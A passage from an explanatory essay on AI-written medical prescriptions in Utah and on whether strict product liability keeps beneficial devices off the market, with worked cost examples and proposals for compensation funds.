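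About three months after the launch, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, but the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. But the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) describes the board's letter of 20 April, which 11 of its 14 members signed. The state kept the pilot going but removed two drugs from the list.

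In October, doctors were still approving every prescription renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The AI had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore have granted about 65 renewals that a doctor questioned. If doctors had checked only a tenth of the AI's renewals, and only after they were granted, they would have seen six or seven of those 65. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that a patient was harmed, and Doctronic's analyses for the state put the early disagreements at minor-to-moderate risk at worst. But a review after the pharmacy has handed over the pills may come too late to stop a patient taking them.

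Utah has meanwhile gone further. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions for acne there on 5 October. Doctors check prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10 per cent a month. The drugs are all creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a late check is much less risky than it would be with blood-pressure pills. Nolla also met the licensing board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

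### Does liability keep useful machines off the market?

Business groups have objected to broad liability in both California and Germany. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 316. In Germany, a representative of the chambers of industry and commerce told parliament that the new product liability bill went further than EU law required and did too little to protect trade secrets. He warned that it could raise prices and make Germany less attractive to businesses, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). At the same hearing, a consumer federation said the bill was too weak.

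Strict liability could deter makers from selling devices that prevent more injuries than they cause. Suppose 10,000 patients use a device that prevents 50 serious injuries and causes 5, and each injury costs $1 million. The maker would owe $5 million, or $500 per patient. If hospitals will pay only $300 extra per patient, the maker withdraws the device, and 50 people suffer injuries instead of 5.

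But the five injuries cost $5 million whoever pays. Liability spreads that loss across all 10,000 patients by adding $500 to the price of each device, rather than leaving five people to bear it so that everyone else pays less. The device saves each patient $5,000 on average, so the extra $500 should usually be affordable. A maker who pays for every injury also has a reason to look for faults nobody has thought of yet, whereas under negligence it only has to look as hard as a careful company would.

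The reply is weaker when courts require the maker to pay for injuries the device did not cause. If the presumptions led courts to charge it for 20 such injuries as well, the cost would rise to $2,500 per patient. The reply is also weaker when insurers cannot estimate the risk, which is likely with a machine that changes after sale.

History also supports the objection. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the market, even though the vaccine prevented far more harm than it caused. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault.

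A similar fund could work for learning machines. The EU directive allows countries to set up schemes, preferably not funded with public money, for injured people who cannot get compensation from anyone. The German consumer federation wants an industry-financed fund if experience shows a need for one. A fund could pay the woman in the morphine example even if no test known to science would have revealed the fault. But it would give makers little reason to look for such faults unless each company's contributions rose with the number of people its machines injured.
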